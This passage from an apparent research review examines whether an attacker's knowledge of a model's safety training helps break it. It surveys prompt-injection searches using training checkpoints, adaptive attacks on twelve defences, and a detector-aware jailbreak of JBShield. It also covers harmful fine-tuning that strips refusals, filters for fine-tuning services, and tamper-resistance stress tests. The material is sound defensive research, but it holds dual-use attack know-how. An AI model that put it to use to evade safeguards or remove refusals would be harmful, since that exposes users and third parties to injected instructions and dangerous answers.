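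The standard test can also underestimate what an ordinary attacker would achieve. SecAlign's designers reported attack success rates of 0% on Llama 3 and 1% on Mistral, but the replication found 6% and 18%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original code, which used one prompt format to search for attacks and another to score them.

The developer can use its access to all the checkpoints for defence. In a small trial, Yang and colleagues trained the defended Llama 3 further on attacks the audit had found. The checkpoint search's success rate on 20 other items then fell from 100% to 50%. Training on text from the standard search lowered it only to 85%. The trial used the same planted instruction in training and testing, so the improvement may not extend to other instructions.

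### Checkpoints, base weights and the recipe

Developers seldom release checkpoints, and when they do, as with Olmo 3, they may also release the recipe. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested attackers who had no checkpoints of the target model. The table gives the results for SecAlign on Llama models.

| What the attacker had | Access to the target | Success | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
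| The target's real checkpoints | Weights | 88% of 50 items | 12%, standard search with equal computing |
| The target's base model, from which to estimate the path of training | Weights | 90% of 20 items | 12%, from the same test |
| Checkpoints of a related model with a similar defence | Prompts only | 63.9% | 0%, text from the standard search |

The reconstructed path replaces the missing checkpoints with blends of the base model's and the defended model's weights in different proportions. The 95% interval for the result is wide, from 69.9% to 97.2%, but even its lower end is far above the standard search's result. This search also used less compute on average than the one with real checkpoints.

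This attacker needs to know which model the defended one came from, but not the algorithm, the data or the order of the training stages. The result therefore measures how much having the base model helps an attacker. It also agrees with the theory of the implicit reward, in which comparing a trained model with its base model reveals what training favoured, whatever the algorithm. A developer who publishes both sets of weights gains little from withholding the checkpoints, at least for a defence like SecAlign. Withholding the base model would block this approach.

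The transfer test is closer to a real attack. Its target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta had trained from Llama 3.1 8B with an updated version of SecAlign. Yang and colleagues used their own SecAlign-defended Llama 3 8B to find a single piece of text that would work across many prompts, then gave it unchanged to Meta's model. It succeeded 63.9% of the time, with an interval from 57.2% to 70.2%. After a very short further search using the target's weights, the text succeeded on 78.3% of 198 items that the search had not used.

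Text from the standard search transferred 0% of the time, but that search had failed to find text that worked across prompts even on the model where it ran, so the comparison is weak evidence about transfer. It does show that checkpoints of a related model can help an attacker who has none for the target.

The other two models provide better evidence about the recipe. The defended versions of Mistral and Qwen2 had gone through the same SecAlign training, and the researchers had checkpoints for both. The text they found using Mistral worked on 89.9% of unseen items on that model, and the text they found using Qwen2 worked on 78.3% on that one. Both worked 0% of the time on Meta's model. Knowing the published recipe and having the checkpoints of a model trained with it were therefore not enough when the base models differed.

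The similarity between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 might fully explain the successful transfer. Yang and colleagues say that attacks transfer when the two models and their defences are similar. Their results support the part about models, but they ran no test that changed the defence and kept the base model fixed. For example, they could have tried the text they found on Llama 3 with StruQ against Meta's model. If it had worked as well as the text from SecAlign, the recipe would have added nothing beyond what a similar base model provided. If it had failed, knowing the recipe would have been part of the explanation.

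The recipe was useful for producing the checkpoints, which the researchers had only because SecAlign's designers had published their code and data and the training fitted on one or two graphics processors. Repeating a large model's safety training would take much more compute, and the copy's checkpoints would not be the same as the original's. But if a defence takes little compute to train and is added to a public model, anyone with the recipe and the base model can make a close copy and study how it changed during training.

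### Repeated attempts

An attacker who plants text in a web page does not know what the user will ask, so text that works across prompts is more dangerous than text that works on only one. The text that Yang and colleagues found for SecAlign-defended Llama 3 worked on 75.3% of 198 unseen items. If p is the success rate of one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

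1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.753, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.247⁵, or about 99.9%. The same text worked 40.0% of the time on 500 items from another dataset, which differed more from the items used in the search. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 92%.

The formula assumes that a failure on one item doesn't make failure on the next more likely. Suppose instead that the text always works on 75.3% of prompts and never on the others. If an assistant handled the same kind of prompt every day, five attempts would succeed no more often than one. The formula would be more accurate for an attacker whose text reached many different users.

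### From injections to refusals

These results concern prompt injections, and the evidence about refusals is much weaker. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues apply the same audit to a version of Llama 3 8B that they had trained further on harmful requests paired with refusals. The standard search succeeded 56% of the time, and the search with checkpoints succeeded 68% of the time. They counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so useless answers could count. Another model also scored how fully each answer met the harmful request, from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.34 with the standard search to 0.50 with checkpoints.

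This test had no baseline that used the same amount of computing. Extra computing alone had added 24 points to the standard search against StruQ on Llama 3, so it could easily account for a gain of 12 points here. The checkpoints also came only from training added after Meta's main safety training, so the test does not show whether checkpoints from that main training would help an attacker get past refusals.

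### Twelve defences and adaptive attacks

Checkpoints helped a simple attack succeed where it would otherwise have failed, but better attacks can break these defences without them. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences, including StruQ and Meta's version of SecAlign. StruQ failed in every case they tested. An automated search succeeded 96% of the time against the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's model, whose designers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks.

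The study covers attackers who have the model's weights, those who send prompts and see the output probabilities, and those who see only the answers. The attacks included one that used the weights directly, one in which a language model was trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and one in which a language model repeatedly revised earlier attempts. People also competed to defeat the defences. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they expected to work best.

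Attacks did not need much access to the model to succeed often. The attack that used the weights directly was tested against only one defence, RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt. Against RPO, that attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%.

Most of the other defences did no better. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which emphasise the user's instructions within the prompt, failed at least 95% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time on HarmBench. Three of the four filters failed about 90% of the time or more when protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time, but it also cut the model's success on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. Adaptive attacks also defeated the remaining two defences, which depended on a secret.

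The results also depended on the underlying model. With no added defence, the search attack succeeded 100% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. With defences added, the rate for GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% to 81%. The attack worked from the systems' responses and used no details of how developers had trained either model, so the difference between the models doesn't measure how much those details would help an attacker. Nor is it evidence that GPT-5 Mini resisted more attacks because OpenAI has not published its full training recipe.

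The attackers' knowledge varied across Nasr and colleagues' study, but with one exception it did not vary in a controlled way. They gave the attacking language model, which was trained by reinforcement learning, the methodology section of each defence's paper. They report no run of the same attack without that section, so its contribution is unknown. The exception is a defence that relies on a secret, which they attacked both with and without knowledge of its design.

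The human contestants had much less information. They did not know which models they faced or that a defence might be present, but they could watch each assistant's reasoning and actions as it handled their text. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. Attackers therefore do not need detailed knowledge of a defence to defeat it when many people can try and can see how the assistant responds.

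The 100% figure is for the whole group. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack. A hundred contestants working independently also try many different ideas, while the search attack ran only once per scenario.

The contest also shows how much success rates depend on who is attacking. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded with a filter called PromptGuard. This is probably because different people entered the two challenges, or because contestants had improved by the time they tried the defended one, rather than because the filter made the model easier to attack. Differences this large between attackers could hide a moderate benefit from knowing about the defence, or be mistaken for one.

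Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give their human testers details of every defence. This is sensible for finding weaknesses before release, but the contest had no group of informed contestants, so it doesn't show how much faster they would have been.

### Knowing the detector

An experiment on jailbreaks comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing about a defence. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked JBShield, a detector that examines a model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. They used one model, Llama 3 8B, and 100 harmful requests. They had full access to the model and the defence throughout, and each request had the same limit on search steps. An attack counted as successful if the detector missed it and another model judged the answer unsafe.

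The attack succeeded 6.1% of the time when it ignored the detector and 53.4% of the time when Derya and Sunar tuned it to the detector. These rates count only the attempts for which the search produced a usable candidate, which were 98 and 88 respectively. As shares of all 100 requests, the rates are 6% and 47%, a slightly smaller gap. JBShield also has a component designed to steer the model back towards refusing. With this in place, the tuned attack succeeded on 30.7% of the 88 attempts.

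Both attacks had the same access, so the difference comes from using knowledge of the detector. Knowledge of how Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse did not contribute, because the detector was added to the finished model.

JBShield's designers had also tested an attack aimed at the detector's workings, and they reported a success rate of 0%. According to Derya and Sunar, the designers did not describe that attack in detail or release code for it. Derya and Sunar also knew how the detector worked, and their attack succeeded about half the time. They had aimed six earlier versions of one attack at the detector, all with the same full knowledge of it, and success ranged from 0% to 50% depending on how the attack used that knowledge.

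They then changed the number of examples used to calibrate the detector, which altered its thresholds, and retuned the attack each time. Success stayed between 43.6% and 64.1%, so it did not depend on one particular calibration. Recalibration is like changing a key, in that it is quick and leaves the design unchanged, but the attackers could see every new calibration. The test therefore doesn't show whether an attack tuned to an old calibration would work against a new one the attacker had not seen.

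Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement for JBShield that examines more of the model's internal activity. When they attacked it with full knowledge of its design, their best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. This suggests that an attacker who knows everything about a defence may still fail most of the time. But the results are weaker evidence for the replacement than they appear, because Derya and Sunar tested their own defence, as JBShield's designers had.

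The replacement also missed 42% of 50 jailbreak prompts from PAIR, an automated method that produces natural-sounding requests and was not designed to evade this detector. Derya and Sunar suggest that such prompts produce internal activity close to that of harmless ones. The 42% is not directly comparable with the 7%, because the detector can miss a prompt without the model giving a harmful answer. Still, one kind of search was only slightly effective even with full knowledge of the detector, while PAIR often got past it without using any such knowledge.

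### Knowledge, computing and skill

The three experiments differ in how well they separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of computation. Yang and colleagues matched the number of search steps in their main comparisons, so their results for injections are the most reliable. Derya and Sunar set a common upper limit but did not match the steps actually used. Nasr and colleagues did not hold computation fixed, so we can't tell how much of their results came from knowledge and how much from computation.

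Skill is harder to control, because an attacker needs it to turn knowledge of a defence into an attack. When JBShield's designers failed to break their own defence, it may have been strong, or they may have missed its weakness. The contestants succeeded without inside knowledge, but a few talented people among them may have made up for what the group didn't know. Published results are also biased towards successful attacks, since researchers who fail to break a defence have less to report.

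None of these experiments changed only the attacker's knowledge of the training recipe. To test its effect, researchers could give copies of one base model different safety training, then randomly assign attackers to receive the correct recipe, the recipe for another copy, or none. All attackers would have the same access, time and compute. Comparing the first two groups would show whether an advantage came from accurate information or from having more ideas to try. For automated attacks, the experiment would take little work to start, because researchers could rerun Nasr and colleagues' learning attacker without the methodology section.

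## Experiments in which the attacker retrains the model

An attacker who can retrain a model can remove its refusals through further training instead of searching for prompts that get past them. The attacker needs either the weights or an account with a fine-tuning service, which is more access than sending prompts requires. The attacker may not need to know how the developer made the model safe.

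### From the 2023 result to later models

The best-known early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which studied how fine-tuning affects safety training. At the time, Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo without showing them its weights or training recipe. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to undo GPT-3.5's refusals, according to a summary in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that ordinary, harmless training data weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent.

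GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so this result doesn't show whether current closed models are vulnerable. Researchers have since found the same weakness in newer open-weight models, mostly in baseline tests without a defence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on harmful examples, which raised the attack success rate from 1.5%, 23.6% and 12.1% respectively to above 95% on all three. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful examples with ten times as many harmless ones and still measured success rates of 96% to 99% on four models.

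*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) reports an attack success rate of about 97% on each of five small models. The training examples and the test requests came from the same public set, so memorised answers may explain some of that success. The damage extended unevenly to requests from four other sets, where the retrained models averaged between 0.31 and 0.85 on a separate harmfulness measure, compared with 0.83 on the original set.

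These attackers used ordinary SFT and did not tailor it to how each developer had trained its model. When success is already above 95%, knowing the training method can add less than five percentage points. It could still reduce the number of examples or the amount of training needed, but not by much for an attack that takes ten examples and costs less than 20 cents.

The open-weight models in these three papers all came out in 2024 or earlier, and none has more than eight billion parameters. Larger or newer models may respond differently.

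### Losing refusals by accident

A customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data isn't trying to remove its refusals and uses no knowledge of its safety training. To test this case, Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on school mathematics problems or examples of database code. They then gave the models harmful requests and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. The table shows the share of requests that the models answered harmfully after five and twenty passes over the training data.

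| Model | Before | Mathematics, 5 passes | Mathematics, 20 passes | Code, 5 passes | Code, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

Every model became less safe, and longer training reduced safety further. (For Qwen2.5 after five passes over the code data, another table in the paper gives 21.8% instead of 27.0%.) Training on code reduced safety more than training on mathematics, but the code dataset had about ten times as many examples, so each pass updated the weights many more times. The difference may therefore have little to do with the subject.

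Zhang, Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. At each training step, the gradient specifies how much to change each weight, and in which direction, to make the model fit the current examples better. The researchers compared the gradient for examples of refusals with the gradients for the mathematics and code data.

The safety gradient was concentrated in a few directions. In Llama 3.1, ten directions accounted for 85% of it, compared with 45% of the mathematics gradient and 35% of the code gradient. It also tended to point against the mathematics and code gradients, so a step that improved the model's mathematics usually undid a little of its safety training. In a few cases the gradients pointed the same way, and training on harmless examples strengthened the model's refusals.

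This fits with elasticity, Ji and colleagues' explanation of why refusals are fragile. According to the gradient measurements, the direction of the training matters as well as the amount of data.

Fine-tuning on harmless data usually removes only some of a model's refusals, but certain examples that look harmless remove far more. Hu and colleagues added 100 examples with no overtly harmful content to a thousand ordinary ones, and the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to an average of 75% over five runs. Goel and colleagues trained the same model on 100 examples of the same general kind and measured a rate of about 20%. The training settings, the other data and the judges all differed, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. If the training settings explain much of the gap, a developer that offers fine-tuning has some control over the damage, because it can choose those settings.

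### Six generic methods compared

An attacker with the weights can choose the training method, and knowing the original recipe might help them choose. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares six generic methods for removing safety training and for restoring it. Four are forms of SFT. The other two are DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitating the preferred answer with comparing it to the rejected one. The researchers ran all six through public software, mostly with default settings, and each method trained a small add-on while the original weights stayed frozen.

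The attacker in this study had the weights of four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GLM-4 9B and Gemma 2 9B. Zhang, Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know the models' internal safety mechanisms. They tested the retrained models on 1,900 harmful questions from four public sets. They classified each answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote among two versions of Meta's Llama Guard classifier and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. On a sample of answers, agreement between these automatic judges and human annotators was 0.84.

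ORPO removed safety training most effectively, while one form of SFT had almost no effect. ORPO was the only method that worked on Gemma 2. The attacks reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Their average score on four tests fell from 74.7 out of 100 to 73.6 after ORPO and to 68.5 after the most damaging method.

The models' original training did not indicate which method would work for undoing it. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that Meta used SFT and DPO to make Llama 3.1 safe, and that the developers of GLM-4 and Gemma 2 used RLHF. They don't mention ORPO in the original training of any of the four models. An attacker who knew that Meta had used DPO, and therefore guessed that DPO would best undo the result, would have chosen a weaker method than ORPO. It is unclear how much weaker, because they rank DPO with most of the SFT methods in one passage and call it largely ineffective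 in another.

DPO was generally the best at restoring safety, although it made Llama 3.1 less useful. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the difference between removal and restoration to the training data. The attack data pairs each harmful answer with a refusal, and the refusals are very similar to each other. DPO uses these pairs to make refusals less likely relative to harmful answers, but unlike ORPO, it doesn't also train the model to imitate the harmful answer word by word.

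The researchers looked for this difference inside Gemma 2 by checking which words the model favoured at each layer when given one harmful question. After DPO, words of hesitation had replaced words of refusal. After ORPO, the later layers favoured harmful content. These results fit the explanation, but a single question is weak evidence.

The restoration data contained a wider variety of safe answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that imitation-based methods fitted the model too closely to the wording of these answers, while DPO taught it the general preference for safe ones. Because the attack and restoration data differed, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. A second set of restoration data worked less well than the first, so the choice of data also mattered.

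When an attack on Gemma 2 had failed, additional safety training with some of the repair methods made the model less safe than if it had been left alone. A defender who receives a model from a stranger may not know whether anyone has tampered with it, so not knowing how a model was trained can be a problem for defenders too.

The researchers also alternated attack and repair for five rounds, using only Llama 3.1 and ORPO. The model's usefulness declined modestly. Over successive rounds, the attacks tended to remove less safety, and the repairs tended to leave more unsafe behaviour.

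In these experiments, general knowledge of published algorithms was enough to defeat all four models. Knowing the recipe might have explained why Gemma 2 resisted most methods. Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect that differences in the original safety data were responsible, but they couldn't check because the developers haven't published those data. An attacker without the recipe could try all six methods, so knowing it would have saved at most five unsuccessful training runs on Gemma 2.

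The study had no comparison group of attackers who knew the recipes, so it doesn't show that a recipe would be useless against a model that resisted all six methods.

### What a fine-tuning service withholds

The customer of a fine-tuning service has fewer choices than someone with the weights. In the arrangement that Zhang, Ma and colleagues describe, the customer supplies training examples but cannot change the model's architecture, the training objective or how the service updates the weights. These limits can hinder an attacker more than not knowing how the model was originally trained. For example, if a service for Gemma 2 offered only SFT, a customer could not use the one method that worked against that model, even if they knew exactly how Google had trained it.

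OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service used in the 2023 result. Its guide *Supervised fine-tuning* states that new users can no longer join the platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says that the company notified customers on May 7, 2026, and that models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. According to a company email that a customer quotes in the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. After that, customers will not be able to retrain OpenAI's models through this service, regardless of what they know about the training.

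While a fine-tuning service is open, the developer can screen the examples that customers submit. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, found that screening training examples or a model's answers one at a time has a fundamental weakness, because items that are each harmless can together convey dangerous knowledge. Hiding the filter's details would not remove this weakness.

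The choice of filter matters a great deal against less careful customers. Hu and colleagues compared two existing content filters with their own, GradShield, which estimates how each example would affect the model's safety. They used each filter to remove harmful examples from the data, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the rest. The table gives the attack success rates after fine-tuning.

| Filter | Explicit harmful answers | Milder toxic content | Nothing overtly harmful |
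|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard removed most of the danger from the explicit examples but much less from the examples that looked harmless. The figures in the last column are averages over five runs, and the results for the two content filters varied widely, so their order is uncertain. Content filters are weak against the harmless-looking examples because they screen for harmful text, and these examples contain none.

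### Filtering by predicted effect

GradShield first fine-tunes the model on all of the customer's data and tests the result for safety. If the model passes, the service releases it without filtering the data, so a customer with harmless data usually faces no extra delay. If it fails, the service scores each example and removes the highest-scoring ones.

Ideally, an example's score would be the difference in safety between a model trained without it and one trained with it. Measuring this directly would mean fine-tuning the model again for every example, so Hu and colleagues estimate it from two gradients. The first is the change to the weights that the example would cause, and the second is the change that would make the model safer. They measure safety on a single harmful request, by comparing how likely the model is to begin its answer with "I", as in "I can't", and with "Sure". An example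 gets a high score if the first change points against the second.

If the scores form two groups, the service sets the threshold for removing examples between them. Otherwise, it removes only examples with unusually high scores. The service then fine-tunes the original model again on the remaining examples and repeats the safety test. If the model still fails, the service can repeat the filtering for a set number of rounds before it rejects the job.

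One round was enough when 10% or 30% of the examples were harmful. At 50%, the attack success rate was 26% after one round and 1% after two. At 90%, it was 95% after one round and 25% after two. A service that followed the whole procedure could reject the 90% job instead of releasing the model.

In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues didn't test GradShield against a customer who knew about it and designed data to get past it. The closest they came was changing the opening words of the harmful answers from "Sure" to "I can help". Training on these answers still made the model more likely to say "Sure", so the score doesn't depend on the examples containing that exact word.

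The researchers also assume that the safety test is accurate, and they exclude data that teach a model to misbehave only on a secret cue or in a coded language. A model trained on such data could pass the test and skip the filter. Like content filters, GradShield scores examples one at a time, though by their effect rather than their text. Whether it shares the weakness that Davies and colleagues found is still untested.

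### Restraining the updates

Other defences keep all of the customer's examples but restrict how far they can change the model. Goel and colleagues do this with a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. A fixed penalty involves a compromise, because a weak one lets harmful data through and a strong one prevents the model from learning the customer's task. Their method instead adjusts the penalty for each batch of examples:

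loss = (1 − w) · task loss + w · KL(new model ‖ original model)

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · s

- The task loss measures how badly the model fits the customer's examples.
- w is the weight on staying close to the original model, with w_min and w_max as its limits.
- s is the estimated risk of the batch, from 0 for harmless to 1 for dangerous.

Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 0.9. A batch of recipes with an estimated risk of 0.05 sets w to 0.14, so the model mostly learns from the examples. A batch of harmful answers with an estimated risk of 0.95 sets w to 0.86, so training mostly keeps the model as it was.

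The risk estimate can come from another language model, which grades the answers, or from a simple classifier that examines the model's internal activity before the model writes anything. The service needs the estimate only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

When all the training data were harmful, the attack success rate with the adjustable restraint was between 1.7% and 9.1% across the five models, compared with about 97% without a defence. A fixed restraint, tested for comparison, kept the rate between 4.3% and 14.0%, so most of the protection in this test came from having any restraint, whether fixed or adjustable. Making the restraint adjustable helped more when the data taught the model to misbehave only on a secret cue. On four of the models, the success rate with the cue was over 90% without a defence, 21% to 46% with the fixed restraint and 4% to 18%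 with the adjustable one. The results were weaker when the data contained nothing overtly harmful, and two of the models still answered about 16% of harmful requests.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues use their finding about gradients in a method they call safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). At each training step, the software computes one update from the customer's data and a second, the safety update, from a single example of a refusal. If the two conflict, it finds the main directions of the safety update and removes the part of the customer's update that lies along them. Otherwise, it leaves the customer's update unchanged.

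In a model with two weights, the safety update might be (0, 1) and the customer's update (3, −2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives −2, and a negative result means the updates conflict. The software removes the second component and applies (3, 0), so the model still learns the task but takes no step directly against its safety training. A real model has billions of weights, but about ten directions were enough to represent the safety update.

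When the three models were trained on harmful data with SPF, each one's attack success rate stayed within half a percentage point of its original value, instead of rising above 95%. SPF barely reduced the models' usefulness. Llama 3.1 solved 84.7% of the mathematics problems after fine-tuning with SPF and 84.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

SPF also held up under longer training, unlike the older defences in the comparison. One older defence restricts how much training can change the first words of an answer, where Qi, Panda and colleagues had found that safety training has most of its effect. When Llama 3.1 was trained on harmful data with this defence, the attack success rate rose from 4.6% after five passes through the data to 26.4% after twenty. With another defence, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data, the rate rose from 25.4% to 64.7%.

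The paper also tests SPF against "adaptive" jailbreaks, but not against a customer who knew about SPF. The researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless code, without trying to evade the defence, and then tried existing jailbreak methods on them. SPF lowered the success rates, to 17.6% for the most successful method on Llama 3.1, compared with 73.5% before any fine-tuning.

Goel and colleagues leave the same gap in their main experiments. They do give a theoretical reason why mistakes in the risk estimate should do limited harm, since the resulting error in the penalty is at most proportional to the estimate's average error. But that average is taken over the training data, which the customer supplies. Someone who knew how the estimate worked could look for data on which it was badly wrong, whereas an honest customer's data would produce errors only by chance.

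All three teams tested their own defences, as JBShield's team had before Derya and Sunar got past that detector. The low rates are good evidence that the new defences work against accidental damage and against customers who submit harmful data without knowing what the service does with it, but much weaker evidence that they work against customers who do know.

Knowledge of these defences would probably help a customer less than it would help someone who also had the weights. GradShield's scores and SPF's safety directions come from gradients, which an outsider cannot compute for a closed model. But anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model without these defences. A developer who releases weights therefore needs safeguards that are built into the weights and survive retraining.

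## Stress tests of safeguards built to survive retraining

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it is meant to survive changes to a model's weights. They usually build one by simulating an attacker's changes during training.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known example is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals taught by DPO, and then repeat four steps:

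1. Copy the model and retrain the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become, and work out which changes to its weights would make it safer.
3. Work out which changes to the original model would keep it useful for ordinary tasks.
4. Apply both sets of changes to the original and discard the copy.

The simulated attack is the inner level of the procedure, and the update to the original model is the outer level. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

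λₛ · E[Lₛ(A(θ))] + λᵤ · Lᵤ(θ)

- A is a simulated attack, drawn from a set 𝒜 that the developer has chosen.
- A(θ) is the model's weights after that attack, which starts from θ and takes a limited number of training steps on harmful data.
- Lₛ is the safety loss, which is low if the model is still safe after the attack.
- Lᵤ is the usefulness loss, which is low if the model works well before any attack.
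- E is the average over the attacks in 𝒜.
- λₛ and λᵤ are positive numbers that set the balance between the two aims.

An exact outer step would have to track how a change to θ alters every later step of the attack, which takes a lot of computing. Tamirisa and colleagues instead approximate the attack as adding a fixed amount d to the weights, so that A(θ) = θ + d, and apply to the original weights whatever change would make the attacked copy safer.

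The average covers only the attacks in 𝒜, so other attacks do not affect the result. Suppose two candidate models are equally useful. The first has a safety loss of 0.1 after the simulated attacks and 0.9 after an attack the developer did not simulate. The second has losses of 0.3 and 0.4. The objective selects the first, although the second has the better worst case. Protection may carry over to attacks that resemble the simulated ones, but the objective does not require it.

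Training can also satisfy the objective without producing lasting resistance to the attack. In one version for removing dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss as high as possible. The model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps, but the simulated attack then quickly recovered. They had more success with a safety loss that pushes the attacked copy towards giving every possible next token the same probability. With this loss, the safeguard eventually held up for the whole simulated attack. For refusals, they used the DPO loss.

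TAR's stated aim is to stop attackers who have the weights and limited computing power, enough for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. This aim does not cover jailbreaks or attackers who could afford a large part of the cost of pretraining, since those attackers could train their own unsafe model.

### The value of knowing the simulated attacks

An attacker who knew what was in 𝒜 could skip the attacks the developer had rehearsed and start with others. Knowledge of a training recipe could therefore help an attacker directly, and it is often public because researchers who propose these defences tend to publish their methods and code.

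An attacker with the weights could get the same information by trial and error, as with the choice among generic retraining methods. Knowing 𝒜 would save a lot of effort if most methods failed and each attempt took a lot of resources, but little if the first or second ordinary method worked.

Help from other AI systems may make this knowledge even less valuable. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once a bad actor has a model to help with the engineering, tamper resistance largely just increases the resources an attack takes. That model could also work through the standard methods for someone who knew nothing about the defence.

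Several teams have tested tamper-resistant safeguards that other researchers designed. None compared attackers who knew how a safeguard worked with attackers who didn't, but we can see in each case whether the successful attack used that knowledge.

### The first durability tests

The early tests changed how researchers evaluate this kind of safeguard, though they are now mainly of historical interest because newer defences have appeared. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and an older defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful requests towards random noise. RepNoise's designers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

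Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the original attack on RepNoise with the designers' own model, code, data and settings, changing only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled at random. They ran the attack five times at each of several learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights). At two of the rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as the model without RepNoise. The designers' published figures were within the range of the new results, but were favourable to RepNoise.

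Three of the original attacks had the same result when repeated on a version of TAR designed to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other small changes also weakened the defences, including different training software and a slightly different prompt format in the final test.

An attacker can shuffle a dataset and try again without knowing anything about the defence. These results therefore provide little evidence of how much such knowledge helps, but they show that the defences could fail against attacks their designers had tested.

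Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that designers make narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. TAR's designers later narrowed their claim. Qi, Wei and colleagues quote them as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds.

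### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

The defences had been hard to compare because every team used its own attacks and measures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, and six fine-tune it on harmful data in various forms. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

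For each model and kind of tampering, software searched 40 combinations of settings for the most harmful result. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they met a harmful request. The researchers counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search could produce models that complied with harmful requests but were too damaged to be much use. One version of Qwen3 8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

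Each of the 21 models had at least one weakness that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. The models with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defence had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. In this group, the Mistral and Qwen models, whose safety training is not publicly documented in detail, did no better than Meta's Llama models. Shorter searches on two larger models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, produced scores of 0.86 and 0.93.

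The attackers in this study had the weights but used no information about how any particular model or defence had been trained. Instead, they searched automatically for the best settings, using 40 runs for each method. Knowing those settings in advance would have saved at most 39 runs per method.

One attack did draw on general knowledge of safety training, by combining harmful fine-tuning with competing objectives, the conflict between helpfulness and refusal that *Jailbroken* identified. It was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. But it averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain fine-tuning of all the weights, so knowing something about why refusals fail added very little to an attack that already worked.

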